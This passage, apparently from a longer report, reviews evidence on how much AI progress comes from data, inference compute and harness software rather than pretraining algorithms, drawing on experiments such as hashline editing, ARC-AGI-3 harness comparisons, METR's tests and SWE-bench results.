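He credits the argument to the AI researcher Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early developers trained models on messy text from the web. Developers now filter it heavily, balance the sources, pay experts to write new material, and use existing models to produce examples of the skills they want. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But that figure leaves out the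 compute used to train BERT, which makes progress look faster than it is. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms themselves were contributing more than in 2022 to 2024, when developers had largely scaled up models and data.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides progress into finer categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He credits changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks methods for handling longer prompts were probably very important, but he could not quantify their effect. Tuning software to particular chips can bring large savings at first, but these soon reach a limit because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Better data improves the best models and lets developers transfer their abilities to small, cheap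 ones. His last category covers changes he thinks cannot sensibly be expressed as training efficiency, including learning from human ratings, long reasoning, tools and interfaces.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests splitting this reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software tuning and 8 for better data. But he chose these factors to show that his account could fit the reduction, and did not measure them separately. He also admits he has no experience training language models.

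Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each of several years from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute would, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. Multiplying these gains gives 44, but the newer text and recipes together were equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, so overlapping gains inflate totals here too.

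Gundlach and colleagues had attributed a gain of only about 3 times to better data. They ran no data experiments and took the figure from a study in which most older web collections came within a factor of 3 of each other, although its researchers claimed a factor of about 10 for their own new collection. Patel and Han included collections from as late as 2025 and scored their models on answers to questions, which carefully chosen educational text can improve a lot. Their models were tiny, and they suspect that a large model has enough spare capacity to cope with worse text. Most of their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can clean a fixed archive only a limited number of times.

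No single estimate of progress in pretraining deserves much trust, because the uncertainty ranges of the published estimates in Ho's review run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training and data, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year is far lower, partly because it covers only the core learning method. Ho also notes that abilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, which is hard to attribute to scale-dependent inventions.

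If the data explanation is right, it weakens the idea that a few major inventions produced nearly all the gains, because filtering web pages and writing exercises is ordinary work, most of which needs no new scientific idea. This work can still be expensive. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A better collection of pretraining text is also of little use until someone pays for another training run.

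### Ord on reasoning models and inference compute

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from using far more compute on every answer. He disputes the view that these models are a clear case of a modest change with a large effect, though they look like one because the first ones took little extra training.

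Ord used the same data as Epoch AI, which had attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to longer thinking. Epoch AI had switched off the new model's extended thinking and compared it with the previous version. Even then, the new model's answers were about twice as long, so some of the gain credited to training came from extra tokens. Ord instead plotted the new model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it produced, and found a nearly straight line. He extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from producing more tokens.

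| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition problems (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice olympiad-qualifier problems (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first of these tests, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Training is a one-time expense, but a company pays for those tokens every time someone asks a question.

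Ord's result covers one pair of models from one company, and he had to assume that the newer model was built from the older one. The split is also less clear than the percentages suggest because, as Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of very long reasoning. If the older model had simply written 30 times as much, it might have gained very little, so most of the improvement probably needed both the training, which took comparatively little compute, and the extra tokens, which took much more.

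Ord's earlier essay for the research group Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), describes how that spending can also be fed back into training. A developer lets a model think at length about many problems, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to produce them more directly. The new model can then think at length and produce better answers still. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned this way. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search through thousands of continuations improved on them. The developers ran 25,000 games with this search, trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured, and repeated the process. Results in Go, mathematics and programming can be checked automatically, but it is harder to tell whether an essay has improved. Where the method works, the developer pays for long reasoning during training, and users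 no longer have to pay for all of it with each answer.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from Epoch AI, argues that the extra cost fades quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, at around a third of the price. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, thanks to better chips, more concise reasoning and small models trained on the output of large ones. It cautions that these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

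Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that 100 times more thinking raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that a better training method more than doubled the slope in one set of smaller experiments. Here too, ordinary refinements to methods and practice tasks can change how much a given amount of compute improves capability.

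Another objection is that AI systems may use more tokens because they are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, notes that a day's work naturally takes more tokens than an hour's work, just as it costs more to hire a person for it. Rising bills show heavier spending relative to the size of the task only if the cost rises as a share of what a human would charge for the same work. Redwood Research suspects that most progress during 2025 did not come from such an increase, although its graphs use invented figures to illustrate the idea. The objection does not apply to Ord's three benchmarks, which compare scores on the same questions.

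### What pretraining results can say about harnesses

The ablations and scaling experiments measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A better prompt, or a harness that lets the model run a program and read the error message, does not change that score, so its measured contribution is zero. The 88% is therefore a share of the pretraining gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for up to 2023, not of all AI progress. They say that reasoning, reinforcement learning and harnesses fall outside their study, and that fine-tuning can make a model much more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

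A reader of Byrnes's article also objected to his putting tools and post-training in a category without numbers. The reader argued that a small model with post-training can match a larger one without it, so researchers can express the difference as a saving in compute. Davidson and colleagues did this for many of the cheap improvements in their survey.

Growth in compute also depends on steady incremental engineering, without which much of it would have been wasted. As developers connect more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Byrnes imagines a company that keeps its chips 60% busy, but the figure drops to 40% when it buys more. Its engineers then work to bring it back to 60%. From outside, the company seems only to have bought more compute. Another reader collected real figures that fit this example: 30% on a single chip in 2019, and 38% to 43% on 16,000 chips for Meta's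 Llama 3.1 in 2024. Patel and Han likewise think recent work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures that grow more common with size.

Incremental improvements also depend on compute, since an improvement can be cheap and effective today only because somebody has already paid for a large model. Ho suggests that training GPT-2 on human ratings, or to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time, though both became very valuable for later models. Chain-of-thought prompting also helped only the largest models at first.

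People inside AI companies report more small gains than the public experiments show. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that leading developers regularly find changes that cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. He guessed that together these changes cut it by a factor of about 4 each year. Byrnes thinks this estimate counts some hardware progress twice, for example when engineers adapt their software to a new chip and credit the whole saving to the software. Amodei knows much more about the training runs, but outsiders cannot check his guess. The reader who collected the chip utilization figures also listed over a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, most of which came after the period they studied.

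Two of their findings are still useful for judging harnesses. Gains measured separately may shrink when combined, so adding up the best results from different harness studies would probably exaggerate the total. A test on one model also may not predict the effect on a larger one. A harness could become more valuable as models improve, as Cotra and Piper expected, or less valuable as developers train the same abilities into the model. Researchers can't use pretraining curves to determine which will happen. They need to change only the software around a model while keeping its weights fixed, then repeat the comparison with a stronger model.

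## How much results change when only the surrounding software changes

In February 2026 Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains an open-source coding harness as a hobby, ran an experiment for about $300 in which he changed only the tool that models use to edit files. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, he reports that the share of his test problems one model solved rose from 6.7% to 68.3%.

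### A different way to edit a file

To edit a file, a model writes out a description of the change, and the harness applies it. Bölük compared three formats for this description:

- In the patch format, which OpenAI's Codex uses, the model writes a block of text that marks the lines to remove and the lines to add. If the block breaks any of several strict rules, the harness can't apply it.
- In the replacement format, which Claude Code and most other coding agents use, the model copies out the old text and then writes the new text. The edit fails if the copy has one space too many, or if the same text occurs twice in the file.
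- In Bölük's own format, hashline, the harness labels each line with its number and a short code calculated from its contents. The model might see `2:f1|  return "world";`. To change that line, it only has to cite `2:f1` and write the new version. If the line has changed since the model read it, the code should no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

Bölük created the test problems by taking random files from React, a popular library for building web interfaces, and putting a small bug in each, such as a swapped operator or a missing check. He gave the model a plain-English description of the bug, had it repair the file, and compared the result with the original. He tested 16 models on 180 problems, with three attempts at each.

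Nearly every model did worst with the patch format. Grok Code Fast 1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, improved tenfold with hashline. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax more than doubled its score. For most models, hashline did at least as well as the replacement format.

A format can matter this much because the model must both work out the repair and express it in a form the harness can apply. If a model works out 70% of the repairs but only a tenth of its edits go through, it will score 7%. The results for Grok Code Fast 1 look much like this, since 6.7 is about a tenth of 68.3. The model could already fix most of the bugs, but its score with the patch format reflected almost none of that ability.

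Failed edits also waste computation, because the model has to try again. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, the model would need an average of about two attempts per successful edit. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens once it stopped retrying.

This explanation also implies that even a perfect editing tool can't raise the score above the share of bugs the model knows how to fix.

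The tenfold gain depends heavily on a poor starting point. OpenAI made the patch format for its own models, so other companies' models had to use a format they may hardly have seen. Elsewhere in the post, Bölük reports more ordinary gains of 5 to 14 points, with about 20% fewer output tokens. His test problems also made editing unusually important. His sample problem included the function's name and a description of what to restore, so the model had little to do except make the edit. On a large project, a developer may spend most of the time finding the cause of a bug, which a better editing tool doesn't help with.

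Bölük designed the winning format himself, but he cites other tests that also showed large effects. In benchmarks from Aider, another open-source coding tool, changing the edit format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the same format because it could not reliably write valid edits. The software company JetBrains compared editing formats and found that none was best for every model and use.

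### Harnesses compared across a leaderboard

Bölük's experiment covers one tool and one type of problem. Hans Gundlach, whose pretraining research appears in the previous section, looked for a wider pattern with three colleagues at MIT. Their paper, *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), analyses published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. The results cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, on benchmarks in subjects including programming, web browsing and science.

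The leaderboard usually runs a model in two harnesses on each benchmark, one specialized for that benchmark and one general-purpose. In the general-purpose harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code. To search the web, for example, it writes and runs a program.

The researchers plotted each score against the fees for running the model and traced the best score each harness achieved at each price. This let them measure how much more one harness cost than another at the same accuracy. They also converted each score p to a logarithmic scale, log(p / (1 − p)), because an extra point is usually harder to gain near the top. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

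In the strongest cases, a specialist harness matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate elsewhere that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress. However, the curve for each harness shows whichever models did best at each price, so two curves may differ in model as well as harness. The differences were large on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code, but smaller and less regular on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

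The researchers also compared each model's results across harnesses. Most specialist harnesses raised average accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a harness that has the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, the specialist harness helped some models and hurt others. Pairs of models ranked in the same order in both harnesses only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Someone choosing a model from a GAIA leaderboard might therefore choose a different one if the organisers had used another harness.

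Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether models or harnesses explained more of the variation in scores. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519, which includes a small correction for the number of variables). Adding the identity of the harness to these two variables improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

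This result does not show that harnesses generally matter more than models. All 18 models came from leading developers and were fairly recent. If the sample had included GPT-2, which can barely do any of these tasks, differences between models would have explained much more. The calculation also holds cost constant, which probably hides some of the difference between models because better models often cost more. Most of the specialist harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so their effect is hard to separate from that benchmark's difficulty.

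The researchers call their analysis a first pass and emphasise two other limits. Nearly all their comparisons use the same general-purpose harness as a baseline, and many of the other harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialist harnesses may also suit their own benchmarks so closely that they would do badly on anything else. The data can't show which parts of a harness matter most, or whether harnesses have improved over time.

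### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 allows a more controlled comparison. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games published by ARC Prize, which designs tests of general reasoning. At each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the aim. The score compares how many actions it takes on each level with how many a person typically needs when first playing the game, and 100% means that it completed every level in no more actions than that. Anyone can play the 25 public games, but ARC Prize bases official scores on a "semi-private" set.

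In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, although it had already completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of the low score to ARC Prize's standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

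OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material (called compaction) instead of deleting it. On the public games, this raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The model also spent less time thinking before each action. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard harness lacked features the model normally relied on.

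OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its uniform setup as fairer to other companies. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested both approaches itself on the semi-private games. Its standard harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. Its "Provider Adapter" preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

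| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by about a third. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On games the model solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

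The gap remained when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* gives its best score as 97.7%. The choice of harness therefore changes which model ranks first, although the adapted scores are now so close to 100% that differences between them mean little.

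Changing the model also had a large effect on this test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the official test in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. If the standard harness stayed much the same over the summer, the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 55 points, compared with 36 for the move to the adapter. But on the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues used, the harness change was larger, at about 3.7 units compared with about 3.0 for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning, so copying the adapter alone could not have taken that model to 98.6%.

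### How much software outside teams had to add

Other developers gave models tools as well as memory. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's model. NVIDIA then ran Opus 5 inside an agent called AVO and scored 100% on the public games. NVIDIA had previously used AVO to speed up programs that run on its chips, and it connected the same agent to the games through a new set of tools.

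NVIDIA attributes AVO's ability to sustain long tasks mainly to two features. A persistent memory stores earlier results and reasoning, so the agent can continue from where it stopped. A supervisor detects when progress stalls and can suggest another approach. The agent completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, compared with the 7,542 that another harness, VISTA, had needed to complete them with Opus 5.

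NVIDIA warns against treating the difference between 30% and 100% as AVO's contribution. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, while NVIDIA used another reasoning setting. The official score also came from the semi-private games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games may be easier. Developers can also study the public games while building a harness.

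AVO's supervisor may not have been necessary. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, an open-source project for building agents, describes a much simpler harness around the same model. The harness writes the current board to one file and adds every move and result to another. The model can search these files, write small programs to test ideas, and save a list of its next actions. The harness carries out those actions and calls the model again. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Strands Agents says its users run the same minimal harness in ordinary products, but it borrowed the approach from PRO-LONG, a research harness that had already done well on ARC-AGI-3.

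Schema, the harness in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), imposed more structure by having the model write each game's rules as a program. The model checked the program's predictions against what had already happened, revised the program where they were wrong, and used it to plan moves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model had scored 13.3% on them with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Part of the gain came from reruns: when a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

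ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its standard harness, because it wants to know what a model can do when it has to decide for itself what to remember, and the people who set the human baseline had no scratchpad or code interpreter. A score from a harness with code tools measures the model and tools together, which is more useful for judging what a finished system can do but less useful for comparing the model with an unaided person.

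### When a more elaborate harness made no difference

In February 2026 a researcher at METR tested whether the most heavily developed harnesses are far better than simple ones. The researcher compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two of the best-known coding harnesses, with METR's own software. The comparison used each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system can complete about half the time.

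METR's simpler harness, ReAct, lets a model take an action, see the result and take another. In its other harness, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex uses a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also uses a loop, but its main agent can start other agents to search code or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

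METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. To judge whether chance could explain the differences, it used bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and repeating the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

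The researcher looked for mistakes that might have put the commercial products at a disadvantage. The researcher read the transcripts where those products did much worse than METR's software. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. The published comparison corrects those scores. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both harnesses. Claude Code still seemed to be improving near that limit, so the researcher ran it again with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

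Some failures came from the way the products organise work. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, the agent used most of its queries on a script that failed to print the answers. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond.

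The comparison does not rule out a moderate improvement. The bootstrap percentages show how often one harness beat the other, but not by how much. METR's versions of the products also had minor flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might have used Codex better than GPT-5 did. The researcher doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be valuable. Earlier METR tests with other models had not found major gains from these products either.

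### What reconciles the findings

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from their baselines. Bölük's patch format prevented some models from making repairs they had already worked out, and ARC Prize's standard harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's models normally keep. Removing such an obstacle can produce a very large gain. METR's ReAct loop has no comparable fault. It already lets a model act, see the result and correct itself, so Claude Code had less to improve. Similarly, in METR's 2024 experiment, a determined effort to improve an agent that already worked added only 8 points.

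Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code, compared with the leaderboard's other harnesses. METR found that Claude Code had no advantage over a simple loop. The tasks and models also differed, but how good a harness looks can depend on what it is compared with. The largest reported gains are therefore better evidence of how much a bad harness can lower results than of how much a good one can still improve.

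A company can also match a harness to the way it trains its models. This helps explain why GPT-6 Astra gained so much when it could keep its reasoning, and perhaps why non-OpenAI models struggled with OpenAI's patch format. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that training Claude inside Claude Code gives Anthropic an advantage, though they can't confirm it. METR's results are evidence against a large general benefit, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each optimised their product for their own models. A poor match may do a lot of harm even if improving an adequate one brings little benefit.

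Tuning to the test probably inflates some of the gains, especially those from specialist harnesses on the leaderboard and from systems that developers built around the public ARC games. It does not explain the Provider Adapter results well, because ARC Prize ran that comparison on semi-private games and OpenAI already uses the added features in its ordinary products. METR's harnesses are also general-purpose, but its researchers have used them on similar tasks for years and may have learned what works on those tasks.

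Some of the specialist harnesses on the leaderboard improved accuracy by generating more attempts or longer reasoning, so part of their gain came from extra inference compute. But the better editing format and the Provider Adapter both reduced token use, so extra compute can't explain their gains. In METR's comparison, a token budget four times larger made little difference.

The kind of task also determines which part of a harness is useful. An agent playing an unfamiliar game has to remember what it learned many moves earlier, so better memory brings a large gain. An agent repairing one line of code may need only a reliable way to make the edit. METR gave its agents long tasks to complete alone, while people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it proceeds. Features that help a programmer notice a bad plan or redirect an agent can be valuable in daily use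 without lengthening the tasks the agent can complete alone.

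## Whether stronger models still benefit from added software

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may not need the harness, the added software that helped the old one. Some engineers think the gains from a harness are temporary because the next model will learn to do whatever the software does today. If they are right, a better harness still improves results with the current model, but these gains do not accumulate from year to year.

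Researchers can test this by running several models in both a simple harness and a rich one. If newer models can already do what the rich harness adds, the gap between the two scores should shrink as models get stronger. Cotra and Piper expected schlep to help stronger models more, which would widen the gap.

### The case that models outgrow their software

The general argument is older than language-model agents. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) writes that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that use computation are the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing power. Researchers who assume a fixed supply of computation can do little to improve a system except build in human knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods outperform the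 systems built on human knowledge.

A harness contains a lot of human knowledge. For example, an instruction to write a plan before editing any files records a developer's belief about how to do the job well. By Sutton's reasoning, a model trained with enough compute should find its own way of working, and the instruction will then be useless or get in the way. But this argument doesn't apply to harness software that generates a hundred attempts and tests each one, because that is a general method for turning computation into better answers.

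Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest precedent. Developers now train models to reason in writing, so users rarely have to ask for it, and telling models to think step by step helps much less than it did in 2022.

*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026), a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space, extends this history to agents. In 2023, Auto-GPT gave models more independence than they could handle, and their mistakes built up over long tasks. Developers retreated to tools in which a person directed each change. They handed control back to the model with Claude Code in February 2025, and after that they also trained models on the kind of work a harness gives them. OpenAI trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and later trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working after the harness compacted its history.

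McAteer describes the result as a cycle in which developers train a model in a harness, the model learns to do part of what the harness did, and engineers delete that part from the harness. His main example comes from Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said his team had recently removed 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task.

The deletion is suggestive, but McAteer gives no scores from before and after it, and a shorter prompt can still come with a lot of software. Compaction is also an awkward example for him because, although OpenAI trained its models to use compacted histories, the harness still has to supply them. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the standard harness deleted old material instead of compacting it. Training a model on a feature can therefore make the model more dependent on it. Guo and colleagues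 likewise expect training to change how work is divided between model and harness, without making the harness unnecessary.

### Shrinking gains on software repairs

Most of the evidence for absorption comes from tests in which an agent fixes bugs in existing software. One such test is SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that human developers have checked for unclear or unfair problems. A common baseline is mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model little more than a command line. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for Claude models in this harness and in three richer ones. The table shows how many points each richer harness added.

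| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | not given |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | not given |
| Gain from "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Some of this decline could reflect a lack of room for improvement. With mini-SWE-agent, the older Sonnet left 47.2% of the tasks unsolved, and the newer one left 35.1%. OpenHands reduced the unsolved share by 29% for the older model and 16% for the newer one, so its contribution fell even relative to the room left. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, but even if a tenth of all the tasks were impossible, OpenHands' reduction in the remaining unsolved tasks would have fallen from 37% to 22%. The Tools harness reduced the unsolved share by nearly the same proportion for both models,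 22% for the older Sonnet and 21% for the newer one. All three models date from 2025, and the scores come from a public leaderboard, which is less reliable than a controlled experiment.

Tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, show a similar pattern among models of a single generation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus 2, which offers only a command line, and 54.7% in OpenAI's better harness, Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini rose from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the smallest, nano, from 37.4% to 52.1%. Nano in Codex thus scored slightly higher than the full model in Terminus 2. The older GPT-5 gained about 25 points from Codex.

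Researchers at Shandong University compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on nearly 500 tasks. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that OpenCode did worse than the other two, whose success rates were equivalent to within 5 percentage points. That equivalence is more informative than METR's failure to find a significant difference, because it rules out a large one. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome in a median of 13% of cases, the same as running one system twice. The cost per task varied by up to a factor of three.

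Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the mini-SWE-agent software behind the official results at about 9,000 lines of Python. People often describe it as a 100-line harness, which makes the result sound more striking than it is. A command line also gives the model access to search tools, compilers and much other software that people wrote over decades. A strong model may need only a little new code because it has learned to use all of this.

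Another test for absorption is whether models still need the harness their developer built for them. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran two models on 80 private tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few tasks, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

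The average for Opus may also combine two opposite effects. Opus scored 9 points lower with Anthropic's harness than with the neutral one on 61 tasks from software projects, but almost 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the split isn't reliable until the experiment is repeated.

Ramp, a company that sells business software, ran a wider comparison of developers' own harnesses with a generic one that offered only a command line. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) reanalyses the results for 13 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest of the models micjm lists, scored 73.4% in its own harness and 73.0% in the generic one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic harness. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra had the largest drops, each scoring 9.8 points lower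 in the generic harness than in their own.

micjm plotted these changes against each model's score on a general intelligence index and found that stronger models tended to lose less. The p-value was 0.051, so if strength made no difference, chance would still produce a trend at least this marked about 5% of the time. Strength accounted for only 30% of the variation. Terra and Meta's Muse Wonder had almost the same index score, but Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points.

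The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. Both models that lost 9.8 points came from OpenAI, and the two that did best in the generic harness came from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's results fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 did worse in a bare terminal than in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the same terminal, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. If Anthropic trains its models to work well from a command line, they will lose little in a simple harness whether or not they are the strongest.

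### A task the strong model could already do

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) reports a small trial that clearly shows the trade-off between model and software. Naresh Jain, the founder of the software company Specmatic, had agents build the same web service from a detailed brief. The service had to answer requests about products, check the data it received, call an ordering system and publish a message after a successful search. Jain accepted a service only if it passed all 178 of his tests, which the agents could not see.

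Half of the runs used what Jain calls a behavioural harness, which gave the agent formal specifications and examples before it started, and tools for checking its work as it progressed. GPT-6 Sol worked inside Codex in every run, so the trial measured the value of adding a layer to a good coding harness.

Sol produced an acceptable application in all 10 runs without the extra layer and in all 10 with it. The layer multiplied Sol's token use by 10.5 and raised its cost from about $0.41 to $2.68 a run. Jain had expected the layer to save tokens by preventing wasted work. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs by itself but in all 10 with the layer. With the layer, Luna was as reliable as Sol alone and cost $0.27 a run, a third less.

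Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference as large as Luna's. Sol's result is harder to interpret because no harness can improve on 10 out of 10. Sol may already have the skills that the extra layer supplied, or the task may have been too easy to require them. Telling these explanations apart would require a task that Sol sometimes fails.

Luna's mistakes help explain why it gained so much. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the trial by an AI agent that writes a blog, reports that Luna's rejected applications each passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. One looked for a password under a slightly wrong name, and others returned the wrong code when a request timed out. Luna could do nearly all of the work, and automatic checks caught the remaining mistakes.

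### When stronger models gain more

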